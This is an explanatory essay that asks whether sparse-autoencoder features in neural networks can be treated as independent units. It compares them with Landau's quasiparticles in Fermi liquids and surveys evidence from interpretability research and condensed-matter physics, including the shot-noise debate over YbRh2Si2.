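# Can neural network features be treated as independent, like quasiparticles?

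## Features, sparse autoencoders and what independence means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually split a network's internal state into simpler parts, called features, and try to work out what each feature responds to and what effect it has. They study most features one at a time, then combine many of these findings to explain the network's behaviour, assuming that each feature acts much the same alongside others as it does alone.

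In the 1950s the physicist Lev Landau showed that a liquid of strongly interacting particles can behave like a collection of nearly independent excitations, called quasiparticles. Writing a network's internal state as a sum of a few features is analogous, but Landau's theory does not guarantee that this will work for a network.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

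Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token that starts as the token's initial encoding. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

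Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer has several parallel units, called heads, which take information from one token's residual stream and add it to another's. The tokens determine how much information each head moves and from where. An MLP layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. One common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons.

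Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer can learn very little from a high value on that neuron. Attention heads and layers are not obviously better units to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations may span several layers.

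The usual alternative is to treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector. The feature's strength on the current input is how far the activation extends along that direction. Individual neurons can mix features that are easy to separate. Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features perfectly.

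A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more features than that must give some of them overlapping directions, and no rotation can remove the overlap. This is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data use superposition when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Superposition causes interference, which is error in the reading of one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions.

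The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value signals the first feature and a negative value the second. This reading is correct whenever at most one feature is active. If both are active with strength 1, h is zero and both appear absent. This happens less often when the features are rarer.

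### Sparse autoencoders

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so they cannot list features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return many more. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on activations from one place in the larger model. It rewrites each activation vector x as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

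Here b is a bias vector and each dᵢ is a decoder direction, a vector of length 1. These vectors are the same for every input, while fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. The last term, e, is the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce. The number of directions n is usually much larger than the dimension of x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on an MLP layer with 512 neurons.

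An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the strengths, in the original design by the rule fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), where training sets the vector wᵢ and the offset cᵢ. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training adjusts both halves, over a very large number of activations, to make the average of the following quantity small:

‖e‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

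The first part is the squared length of the error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Later designs control sparsity in other ways, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

A small invented example shows the trade-off. Let the activation be x = (3.6, 0.8, 0.1), the bias b = (1, 0, 0), and the dictionary directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₃ = (0, 1, 0) and d₄ = (0, 0, 1). With f₁ = 2, f₂ = 1 and the other strengths at zero, the reconstruction is (3.6, 0.8, 0). The error is (0, 0, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.01. If λ is 0.2, the training quantity is 0.01 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.61. Turning on the fourth feature at strength 0.1 would remove the error but raise the total to 0.62, so minimising the total means leaving that small component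 out. Strengths of 2.6 on d₁ and 0.8 on d₃, with the others at zero, give the same reconstruction as the first pair but a higher total of 0.69.

Many researchers call the units of an SAE latents, and keep the word feature for whatever the network itself uses. This distinction is reasonable because a good reconstruction does not show that the latents match the network's features. The reconstruction is also not always good. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. The model's language-modelling performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

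Researchers intervene on a feature to find out what it does. In an ablation, they subtract the feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activation, run the rest of the network on the altered vector, and measure the change in the output. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activation to push the model's behaviour one way, for example towards refusing a request. Both methods give limited causal evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, uses refusal as its worked example. An intervention that changes how often a model refuses shows that intervening there matters under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold against new attempts to get round it.

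### Four meanings of independence

Bricken and colleagues hoped to split a model into "independent components, each of which we can understand on its own". Calling components "independent" can mean at least four different things.

Calling features independent can mean several things. Features are additive in the activation if their contributions sum to the activation vector. They are additive in behaviour if their effects on the output sum. For example, if ablating one feature lowers the score of some answer by 2 and ablating another lowers it by 3, ablating both should lower it by 5. Features are reproducible if a new SAE trained on the same network would contain the same ones. They are persistent if a feature found at one layer keeps its identity through later layers.

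An SAE's description of an activation is additive by construction. Its decoder can only add, and the error term takes up anything left over, so the equation holds exactly for any dictionary, even one made of random directions. Additivity in this sense is therefore not evidence about the network. Random directions are also a practical concern, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Some researchers have dropped the purely additive format. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms to the decoder for combinations of features.

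Even at a single layer, an additive decoder does not imply that the set of active features grows in a simple way as the input becomes richer, because the encoder that sets the feature strengths is nonlinear. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on a noun with those active on the same noun after one or more compatible adjectives, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's features switched off, and the share rose as adjectives accumulated. The decoder was also additive in tests on synthetic data built from known directions, but there sufficiently wide SAEs came close to the simple pattern, in which existing features stay on and new ones join them.

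Even when two features' contributions add perfectly in the activation, their effects on behaviour may not add, because of what later layers compute. Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds the first two numbers of the example vector, subtracts 3.5 and applies a ReLU. On the full vector, its value is 4.4 − 3.5 = 0.9. Ablating feature 1 lowers the sum to 2.4, and ablating feature 2 lowers it to 3.0. Both sums are below 3.5, so either ablation alone reduces the neuron's value to zero, a drop of 0.9. If these effects added, ablating both features would reduce the value by 1.8, but the actual drop is 0.9 because the value cannot fall below zero. The difference of 0.9 between the sum of the separate effects and the joint effect is an interaction.

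Without the ReLU, the separate effects would be 2.0 and 1.4, and the joint effect exactly 3.4. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove more generally that effects on behaviour are guaranteed to add if everything between the ablated activation and the measured output is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) over the activations tested. Transformers contain many operations that are not affine, so how far their behaviour departs from additivity has to be measured. Ma and colleagues found some departure in all 57 settings they examined, though many of the departures were small.

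The example vector also shows why a good additive fit does not guarantee reproducibility. One SAE might contain d₁ and d₂, and another d₁ and d₃. Both are additive and can reconstruct the vector with the same error, but they describe it with different features. Even d₁, which they share, has strength 2 in one description and 2.6 in the other. The sparsity penalty favours the first description here, but in practice it does not always decide between such alternatives. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of them. This may matter less than the figure suggests, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features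 that do recur carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction. Still, interpretable features need not be unique, as Joshi and colleagues point out, so a convincing label on one feature does not rule out other ways to divide up the activation.

Whether a feature persists depends on later layers that the SAE was not trained on. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of what they read. If a later layer adds (−2, 0, 0) to the example vector, it removes feature 1's contribution, but the decomposition at the earlier layer remains as exact as before. Features can also change gradually. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries trained on several layers at once, in which the directions of some features drift from layer to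 layer.

The noun experiment is also relevant to persistence. Bolik and colleagues took the features that disappeared from a noun when an adjective was added and looked for them at earlier layers, using the same SAE as a detector. In the middle layers of a small Gemma model, roughly 60% of the missing features had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The network may have already used these features, in which case the loss would partly result from inspecting a single layer. This would not explain the remaining features, which had not been active earlier.

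### Where explanations rely on independence

Standard SAE evaluations measure reconstruction, sparsity and how well a short description fits a feature. Ma and colleagues observe that we can't tell from these measures when separately studied features will combine into a faithful explanation or a predictable intervention. Researchers still routinely combine them. A typical explanation of one output lists the features active on the input, each with a label that someone wrote by looking at that feature alone. A developer who steers with two directions at once usually has evidence only about each direction on its own.

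Finding circuits relies more heavily on the assumption that features are independent. A circuit is a set of connected features that account for some behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Shi and colleagues describe a method that uses a linear approximation to estimate each feature's effect on the task separately, then keeps the features whose effects pass a threshold. Circuits of about 100 features found this way explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, so treating features separately can work. But it can miss features when either of two is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so a search based on measured single effects would discard both.

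Circuits that run across layers also require persistence, or at least a reliable way to match a feature at one layer with its successor at the next. Anyone who retrains an SAE and reuses the old labels is assuming reproducibility, which a low reconstruction error does not guarantee.

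## Landau's quasiparticles and the conditions under which they exist

Physicists faced a similar problem with metals. The electrons in a metal repel one another strongly, yet a model that ignores the repulsion gets many of the metal's properties roughly right, such as how its heat capacity changes with temperature. Vignale (2022), in *Fermi Liquids*, estimates the repulsion in sodium at about 4.29 electronvolts per electron. The Fermi energy, which sets the scale of the electrons' kinetic energy, is about 3.24 electronvolts, so the repulsion is too large to treat as a small correction.

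Landau's *The Theory of a Fermi Liquid* (1956) explained why the simple model works. The theory requires low energy, a liquid that has not gone through a phase transition, and excitations that last long enough to count as particles. It does not assume weak interactions, as the journal editors Andreev and Fomin (2014) point out in a note on the paper and its sequel, "Oscillations in a Fermi-liquid".

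### The free Fermi gas

Electrons and atoms of helium-3, the lighter isotope of helium, are fermions. Two identical fermions cannot occupy the same quantum state. Most of Landau's theory follows from this rule, called the Pauli exclusion principle.

In a gas of fermions that exert no forces on each other, each state has a definite momentum k and a spin, which is either up or down. A particle of mass m in that state has energy k²/2m. At zero temperature, the particles fill the lowest-energy states, one particle to a state, and the filled states form a ball in momentum space. This ball is the Fermi sea, its boundary is the Fermi surface, and its radius is the Fermi momentum. The Fermi energy is the energy of a particle at the boundary.

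The two basic ways to excite the gas are to add a particle outside the ball and to remove one from inside it, which leaves a hole. Moving a particle from inside to outside creates both a particle and a hole. A list of changes in occupation, written δn, describes any excited state. The entry δn is +1 for a state that has gained a particle, −1 for one that has lost a particle, and 0 for the rest. Since the particles do not interact, the energy of the excited state is a sum over this list.

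A small amount of heat excites only the particles near the Fermi surface of the gas. A particle far below the surface cannot absorb that heat because the states around it are all full. The number of particles that can be excited grows in proportion to the temperature, and so does the heat capacity. Electrons in metals show the same behaviour at low temperature, even though they repel each other.

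### Switching on the interaction

Landau imagined starting with this gas and slowly turning on the forces between its particles. According to Schulz's *Fermi liquids and non-Fermi liquids*, this assumes that the energies of the lowest states change smoothly, with no phase transition, as the interaction grows from zero to its real strength. Each low-energy state of the gas then turns into one low-energy state of the liquid, and the same δn values label both.

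Suppose a gas has one extra particle of momentum p just outside the Fermi sea. Forces between particles conserve total momentum, so the state still has momentum p after they are switched on. But it now consists of the extra particle and the disturbance that particle has caused in the others around it. This combination is a quasiparticle, with the same charge, spin and momentum as the original particle but generally a different mass. A hole turns into a quasihole in the same way, and most physicists use "quasiparticle" for both.

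In the liquid, δn counts quasiparticles rather than the original particles. The original particles constantly scatter off each other, so even at zero temperature some of them have momenta outside the Fermi sea. The quasiparticle description still has a sharp Fermi surface, and Vignale notes that its radius is the same as in a free gas of equal density.

The theory describes excitations above the lowest-energy state but does not give the energy of that state, which depends on particles deep in the sea. The existence of quasiparticles is a hypothesis, which Schulz calls reasonable but theoretically unproven. Schulz adds that, except when interactions are small, it does not seem possible in general to derive the theory from the forces between the particles.

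### Why quasiparticles last

A quasiparticle eventually decays by colliding with others and giving up its momentum and energy. The energy of anything short-lived is uncertain by an amount proportional to its decay rate. The concept of a quasiparticle is therefore useful only when the quasiparticle's decay rate is much smaller than its energy, measured from the Fermi surface.

The exclusion principle makes this happen. Suppose a quasiparticle has a small energy ε above the Fermi surface and collides with a particle inside the sea, at a depth a below the surface. Both must end up in empty states, and at zero temperature all the empty states lie above the surface. Call their final energies b and c. Energy conservation requires

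ε = a + b + c

where none of the three can be negative. Choosing a and b fixes c, so the possible outcomes fill a triangle in the plane of a and b, with two sides of length ε and an area of ε²/2. The number of ways to decay, and with it the decay rate, is proportional to ε². In two dimensions a more careful calculation adds a logarithm, but the rate still falls faster than the energy.

The strength of the interaction affects the decay rate, Cε², only through the constant C. The ratio of decay rate to energy is therefore Cε. A stronger interaction makes C larger, which narrows the range of energies where quasiparticles are well defined. However large C is, the ratio still approaches zero as the energy does.

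The interactions must therefore be switched on over a time longer than about 1/ε, to avoid blurring the state's energy, but shorter than the quasiparticle's decay time, which is about 1/(Cε²). Close to the Fermi surface, the decay time is much longer than 1/ε, so both conditions can be met.

Vignale points out that the argument is circular, because the conclusion that quasiparticles are long-lived rests on the assumption that they exist and fill a Fermi sea. The argument shows that the theory is self-consistent but does not prove that any given liquid obeys it. In the failures described below, the starting assumption is wrong.

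### The energy of many quasiparticles

Landau's central formula gives the energy of an excited state as a function of the whole list of occupation changes:

δE = Σₖ εₖ δnₖ + (1/2V) Σₖ Σₖ′ f(k, k′) δnₖ δnₖ′

The first term adds up the energies of the separate quasiparticles. The second adds an interaction f for every pair of them, divided by the volume V of the liquid. The factor of one half is needed because the double sum counts each pair twice.

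If two quasiparticles of energies 2 and 3 are added, their total energy is 5 + f/V, where f is the interaction between them and V is the volume of the system. For a single pair in a large volume, this correction is negligible. But a real excited state contains an enormous number of quasiparticles, and each one's energy shifts by the sum of its interactions with all the others. Landau's theory accounts for most of the interaction between quasiparticles through this average shift.

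The pair term can be as large as the first term, even though it looks like a higher-order correction. Suppose a thin shell of thickness d is added to the Fermi sea. The number of added quasiparticles is proportional to d, and so is their average energy above the old surface, so the first term is proportional to d². The number of pairs is also proportional to d², and f does not shrink near the surface, so the pair term is of the same order. A term for triples would be proportional to d³, which is much smaller when d is small, so Schulz can leave it out. Even when Landau's theory holds, then, a Fermi liquid has a pair interaction, which may be strong.

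The effective mass m∗ is one of two kinds of number that summarise the theory. Near the Fermi surface, a quasiparticle's energy rises linearly with its momentum, and m∗ is defined as the Fermi momentum divided by the slope of that line. A heavier quasiparticle moves more slowly at the same momentum.

The others are the Landau parameters, which describe f. Near the Fermi surface, f depends only on the angle θ between the two momenta and on whether the two spins match. Physicists write the dependence on angle as a sum of standard functions of θ, and multiply each coefficient by the density of states to get a dimensionless number. F₀ measures the part that is the same at every angle, and F₁ measures the part that varies as cos θ. A second set, written F₀ᵃ, F₁ᵃ and so on, describes the difference between matching and opposite spins. All of these parameters are zero in a free gas.

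The effective mass and F₁ are not independent. Imagine watching the liquid from a frame in which it moves past at a small velocity v. A quasiparticle of momentum k must gain energy k·v, whatever its effective mass. Part of the gain comes from the shift in its own momentum, and equals (m/m∗) k·v. The rest comes from its interaction with all the other quasiparticles, which have shifted too, and equals (m/m∗)(F₁/3) k·v. The two parts have to add up to k·v, so

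m∗/m = 1 + F₁/3

Vignale writes the same relation without the 3, because he defines the parameters differently. The argument applies only to liquids that conserve momentum, so it works for helium-3 but not directly for electrons in a crystal, which can pass momentum to the lattice of atoms.

F₀ controls how hard the liquid is to compress. Relative to a free gas of the same density, the compressibility is

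κ/κ₀ = (m∗/m) / (1 + F₀)

A larger effective mass puts more states in each small range of energy, which makes the liquid easier to compress. A positive F₀ makes the liquid harder to compress because added quasiparticles repel each other. The response to a magnetic field follows the same formula, with F₀ᵃ in place of F₀.

### The residue

The quasiparticle residue, Z, measures how much of the original particle remains in the quasiparticle. In a free gas, the occupation of the original particle states drops from 1 to 0 at the Fermi surface. In a Fermi liquid, some states inside the surface are empty and some outside are full, so the occupation drops by a smaller amount, Z, which lies between 0 and 1.

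Z also shows up when an experimenter adds or removes one electron. The spectral function A gives the strength of the liquid's response at each momentum and energy. Senthil (2008), in *Critical fermi surfaces and non-fermi liquid metals*, writes it near the Fermi surface as

A = (1/π) Zγ / [(ω − vq)² + γ²]

Here ω is the energy, q is the distance of the momentum from the Fermi surface, v is the quasiparticle's speed and γ is its decay rate. The formula describes a peak at the quasiparticle's energy, with area Z and a width set by γ. Because γ falls as ω², the peak becomes very sharp near the Fermi surface. The remaining 1 − Z of the response spreads over a wide range of energies.

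Landau quasiparticles exist only if the decay rate vanishes faster than the energy and Z stays above zero. *Unconventional non-Fermi liquid state caused by nematic criticality in cuprates* (2016) states both of these separate requirements. They usually hold or fail together, though the paper also describes a model in which the decay rate vanishes faster than the energy but Z goes to zero.

The theory can still hold when Z is small, because the formula for δE does not contain Z and a peak with an area of 0.01 can be as sharp as one with an area of 0.9.

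### Liquid helium-3

Helium-3 is the standard test case because it has short-range forces and no crystal lattice. Schulz gives m∗/m ≈ 3, F₀ ≈ 9 and F₁ ≈ 5. Putting F₁ = 5 into the mass relation gives 1 + 5/3 ≈ 2.7, which matches the quoted mass ratio to within rounding.

*Neutron Star Matter as a Relativistic Fermi Liquid* (Friman and Weise, 2019) compares the matter inside neutron stars with helium-3 and gives helium-3's parameters at two pressures. The masses and compressibilities below follow from those parameters and the formulas above.

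| Pressure | F₁ | m∗/m | F₀ | Compressibility relative to a free gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.4 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 0.27 |
| 27 bar | 12.8 | 5.3 | 68.2 | 0.08 |

At zero pressure, liquid helium-3 is nearly four times harder to compress than a free gas of the same density, and at 27 bar it is about thirteen times harder. At the pressure where it freezes, according to *Considerations on the Mechanisms and Transition Temperatures of Superconductors* (2010), the effective mass is about 6 times the bare mass, the compressibility is about 15 times smaller than it would be without interactions, and the magnetic response is about 25 times larger.

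These corrections are very large, yet helium-3 remains a Fermi liquid right up to freezing. *On the dynamic distinguishability of nodal quasi-particles in overdoped cuprates* (2022) finds that Landau's picture still holds at the onset of freezing, but only in a very narrow temperature range. A large constant in the decay rate would produce such a narrow range.

Schulz stresses that the theory does not predict the values of the Landau parameters, which have to come from experiment. A theory with enough free parameters can fit anything, so it matters that Landau's also makes predictions beyond the fitted values. For example, it predicted a new kind of wave in the liquid, called zero sound, which experimenters later observed in helium-3.

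### Strong interactions can leave good quasiparticles

Effective masses are much larger in heavy-fermion metals than in helium-3. These metals are compounds, often of cerium or ytterbium, in which the mobile electrons interact with electrons that stay close to the atoms. Vignale gives effective masses of hundreds of electron masses. *Quasiparticle properties below coherence onset in YbAl3 nanostructures* (2026) cites a smaller value, 25 to 30 electron masses, for YbAl₃, a compound of ytterbium and aluminium, and describes how fully well-defined heavy quasiparticles emerge as it cools. In heavy-fermion metals, Z can be orders of magnitude below 1.

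In some systems a strong interaction even keeps quasiparticles from decaying. Verresen, Pollmann and Moessner (2018), in *Strong quantum interactions prevent quasiparticle decay*, start from the standard result that a coupling g between two quantum states with energies +E and −E pushes those energies apart, to ±√(E² + g²). With E = 1 and g = 2, the levels move from ±1 to about ±2.24.

Verresen and colleagues replace one of the two levels with a continuum, an unbroken range of states with several particles each. With weak coupling in three dimensions, a quasiparticle whose energy falls inside the continuum decays into those states. A strong enough coupling pushes its energy below the continuum, so it has no states to decay into. In their solvable model, the quasiparticle then never decays, and its residue approaches one half as the coupling grows.

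The effect also appeared in numerical simulations of a triangular magnet, where an approximate theory had predicted that the magnetic excitations would decay. Existing measurements on the magnet Ba₃CoSb₂O₉ are consistent with the effect. A similar magnet with larger spins, where the quantum interactions are weaker, does show decay.

This mechanism does not explain Landau's quasiparticles, as Verresen and colleagues acknowledge. It requires an empty range of energy below the continuum, but in a Fermi liquid the continuum starts right above the lowest-energy state. Still, it is a clear example of quasiparticles that decay when the interaction is weak and survive when it is strong.

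### Instabilities of the Fermi surface

The simplest way a Fermi liquid can fail is through an unstable Fermi surface. Changing the radius of the Fermi sea by a small amount d changes the energy by an amount proportional to (1 + F₀)d². If F₀ is below −1, this change is negative, so the liquid can lower its energy by changing its density, and the uniform state collapses. Similarly, if F₀ᵃ is below −1, the sea of up spins grows, the sea of down spins shrinks, and the liquid becomes magnetic. Physicists call these Pomeranchuk instabilities. Higher Landau parameters have their own thresholds, beyond which the Fermi surface changes shape.

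Stability depends on the sign of the parameter as well as its size. Helium-3 at 27 bar has F₀ = 68 and is stable, while a liquid with F₀ = −1.1 would not be. The parameter that brings helium-3 closest to instability is F₀ᵃ, which Schulz puts at about −0.7. That is still above the threshold, but it makes the liquid respond to a magnetic field about ten times as strongly as a free gas would.

The Cooper instability is more striking because it has no threshold. It concerns pairs of quasiparticles with opposite momenta, k and −k. The exclusion principle leaves most pairs few states to scatter into, but these pairs have zero total momentum, so each can scatter into any other opposite pair on the Fermi surface while conserving momentum. The effects of all these scattering processes add up.

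Schulz follows the effect with the renormalization group, a method that removes the states furthest from the Fermi surface a little at a time and adjusts the remaining interactions to make up for them. Let ℓ measure how far this has gone, so that the remaining states lie within an energy Λe^(−ℓ) of the surface, where Λ is the starting range. Landau's interaction f does not change along the way. In two dimensions, the interaction U between opposite pairs obeys

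dU/dℓ = −U²/4π, so U(ℓ) = U₀ / (1 + U₀ℓ/4π)

A repulsive interaction (U₀ > 0) fades away at low energy. If the interaction is attractive (U₀ < 0), it grows, and the formula becomes infinite at ℓ = 4π/|U₀|. The calculation stops being reliable before that point, but it shows that the attraction becomes strong and the pairs bind. The metal then becomes a superconductor, or, in the case of helium-3, the liquid becomes a superfluid.

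Any initial attraction, however weak, eventually reaches this point, and its strength only sets the energy scale at which it does. That scale is about 3.5 millionths of Λ for U₀ = −1 and about a hundred-billionth of Λ for U₀ = −0.5. At zero temperature, even the weakest attraction destroys the Fermi liquid. Above the temperature corresponding to the energy scale, the Fermi liquid survives, which is why Landau's theory describes many metals well at temperatures where they do not superconduct.

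### One dimension

In one dimension, any interaction between the particles, whether attractive or repulsive, destroys the quasiparticles. Experimenters can approximate this case with electrons in very thin wires.

Quasiparticles fail in one dimension because particle-hole pairs with the same small momentum have almost the same energy. The Fermi surface shrinks to two points, one for particles moving right and one for particles moving left. Moving a particle from just inside one of these points to just outside, with a small change of momentum q, creates a particle-hole pair. In two or three dimensions such pairs have a wide range of energies, because the particle can travel at any angle to q. In one dimension the angle cannot vary, and Vignale shows that all the energies lie between vq − q²/2m and vq + q²/2m. For small q this range is very narrow compared with vq. With so many states at almost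 the same energy, even a tiny interaction mixes them completely, and the smooth one-to-one match with the free gas breaks down.

The result is a Luttinger liquid. Its basic excitations are waves of charge and waves of spin, which generally travel at different speeds. An electron added to the wire breaks up into these two kinds of wave, so its charge and spin move apart. The electron's momentum can divide between the waves in many ways, each with a different total energy, so the spectral function has no quasiparticle peak and Z is zero.

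Other long-lived excitations can still exist. *Decay of fermionic quasiparticles in one-dimensional quantum liquids* (2013) describes fermions that physicists can construct from the waves of a Luttinger liquid, rather than from electrons with a disturbance around them. Their decay rate falls as the eighth power of their energy, far faster than the square in Landau's theory, even when the original particles interact strongly. A one-dimensional liquid can therefore have nearly independent units, but not ones that match the original particles.

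### Quantum critical points and strange metals

Quasiparticles can also disappear in three-dimensional metals, at some quantum critical points. A quantum critical point is a continuous phase transition at zero temperature, which experimenters reach by changing something other than temperature, such as pressure, magnetic field or chemical composition. Z shrinks as the metal approaches some of these transitions, and reaches zero at the transition.

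Senthil asks what happens to the Fermi surface when Z vanishes. His clearest example is a metal that turns continuously into an insulator. Adding or removing an electron in the insulator takes a minimum energy, the gap. This gap has to close as the insulator approaches the transition, and it should close at exactly the momenta that make up the metal's Fermi surface. He concludes that the surface stays sharp at the critical point. The jump in occupation disappears, but a kink remains at the same momenta, and a broad power law replaces the peak in the spectral function. So a sharp Fermi surface is not enough to show that a metal has quasiparticles.

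Model calculations support the idea that the residue can vanish. *Non-Fermi-liquid at (2+1)d ferromagnetic quantum critical point* (2016) tracks the residue Z in a two-dimensional model as the temperature falls. Z stays close to 1 away from the critical point, but at the critical point it drops on cooling and extrapolates to zero at zero temperature.

The effective mass is a less reliable guide than Z to whether quasiparticles exist. It often grows as Z shrinks, and many experimenters look for a diverging mass as a sign that quasiparticles are breaking down. But *Weak magnetism and non-Fermi liquids near heavy-fermion critical points* gives an approximate calculation in which Z falls to zero over an entire Fermi surface while the mass stays finite, so the breakdown could not be detected by measuring heat capacity.

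Some physicists think it is an overstatement to say that quasiparticles fail near certain critical points. *Strong coupling theory of heavy fermion criticality II* (2016) proposes calling the excitations there "critical quasiparticles". Z vanishes at zero energy and zero temperature, but at any temperature above zero the calculation still gives well-defined quasiparticles with properties that depend on the energy. Since every experiment takes place above zero temperature, the disagreement is partly about how much Z and m∗ can change before the excitations should no longer be called quasiparticles.

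Strange metals are the hardest cases for the quasiparticle picture. Their electrical resistance rises in direct proportion to temperature, starting from the lowest temperatures. They include copper-oxide superconductors above their transition temperature, several heavy-fermion compounds and twisted bilayer graphene. Nikolaenko, Sachdev and Patel (2023), in *Theory of shot noise in strange metals*, note that the scattering rates inferred from resistance measurements approach kT/ħ, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and ħ the reduced Planck constant. A typical thermal excitation has an energy of about kT. If these rates are right, it decays in about the minimum time that quantum mechanics requires to identify its energy. Cooling does not make the energy easier to identify, because the decay rate and the energy both fall in proportion to temperature.

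In one family of theories, the electron splits near a critical point, much as it does in one dimension. In *The Sound of Electrons Shattering*, Patri, Yu and colleagues (2025) study models in which the electron splits into a holon, which carries its charge, and a spinon, which carries its spin. No one has shown that this happens in any particular strange metal, but such models make predictions that differ from Landau's.

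### Photoemission and resistance

The most direct test for quasiparticles is photoemission. Experimenters shine light on a metal, measure the energy and direction of the electrons that come out, and work out the energy and momentum each had inside. This gives the spectral function for the occupied states. In a Fermi liquid, it has a peak whose width shrinks faster than its energy as the momentum approaches the Fermi surface. In a non-Fermi liquid, the peak is broad or missing. A peak with a very small Z is easy to overlook, so a broad spectrum alone is weak evidence against quasiparticles. Neutron scattering provides a similar test for magnets and liquid helium.

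Resistance is much easier to measure. Thermal excitations in a Fermi liquid have energies proportional to T, so they scatter off each other at a rate proportional to T². If this scattering dominates, the temperature-dependent part of the resistance is also proportional to T². Resistance proportional to T at very low temperature is therefore the usual first sign of a strange metal.

Resistance alone is not enough to tell whether a metal has quasiparticles, because electrons also scatter off phonons, which are vibrations of the crystal lattice. In ordinary metals at higher temperatures, phonons alone make the resistance proportional to T. This explanation normally fails at low temperature, where few phonons remain, but it could still hold in a material with some unusually low-frequency vibrations.

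### Shot noise in YbRh₂Si₂

Shot noise is a more specific test. If charge arrives in separate packets at random times, the current fluctuates, and larger packets cause larger fluctuations. For independent electrons that arrive at random, the noise power is 2eI, where e is the electron's charge and I is the average current. The Fano factor is the measured noise divided by this value. A perfectly smooth fluid of charge would have a Fano factor of zero.

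In Landau's theory, a short wire with impurities has a Fano factor of 1/3 if the electrons pass through without exchanging energy. If they exchange energy with each other but lose none to the lattice, it is √3/4, or about 0.43. Chen, Lowder and colleagues (2022), in *Shot noise in a strange metal*, cite a theoretical result that the second value holds even when Z is tiny and the Landau parameters are large. Heavy quasiparticles should therefore be as noisy as light ones. In Landau's picture, the noise can be much lower only if the electrons lose energy to phonons.

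Chen and colleagues made wires from YbRh₂Si₂, a heavy-fermion strange metal. The wire in their main measurement was 660 nanometres long, 240 wide and 60 thick. Between 3 and 10 kelvin, its noise was well below what a Fano factor of 1/3 would give, and two more wires behaved the same way. The noise in a gold wire, measured for comparison, matched the predictions for a Fermi liquid. To check whether phonons were suppressing the noise, they measured a YbRh₂Si₂ wire about 30 micrometres long, in which electrons have time to lose energy to the lattice. They calculated from this measurement that the effect of phonons was more than 35 times too weak to explain the low noise in the short wires. They concluded that well-defined quasiparticles do not carry the current.

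The result fitted some theory. Nikolaenko and colleagues calculated the noise for a model strange metal without quasiparticles and found a Fano factor that falls to 1/6 when the interaction is strong. Their model still has noise even though it has no discrete carriers, so a low but nonzero Fano factor would be a sign of lost quasiparticles.

The main objection is that phonons may have reduced the noise in the wires after all. Polyak, Khrapai and Tikhonov (2024), in *What can we learn from nonequilibrium response of a strange metal?*, reanalysed the published data. From the long wire, they estimated that the main short wire should have a resistance of about 6 ohms at 3 kelvin, but the measured value was 36 ohms. They think most of the difference comes from the contacts, where the current spreads out and crosses between the YbRh₂Si₂ film and its gold covering. If so, much of the measured voltage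 came from the contacts rather than the narrow wire.

Chen and colleagues had argued that the contacts did not contribute much, because the resistance of the wires changed with temperature and magnetic field just as that of the uncut film did. Polyak and colleagues reply that the contact resistance would be roughly proportional to the film's resistivity, so it would change in the same way. They also estimate that an electron loses energy to phonons over a distance of about 1.4 micrometres at 3 kelvin. Their formula gives only about 0.3 micrometres at 7 kelvin, half the length of the short wire, so on these numbers phonons cannot be ignored. Their simulation gave less noise than Chen and colleagues had measured, and they suggest that noise from the amplifier and the contacts may make up the difference.

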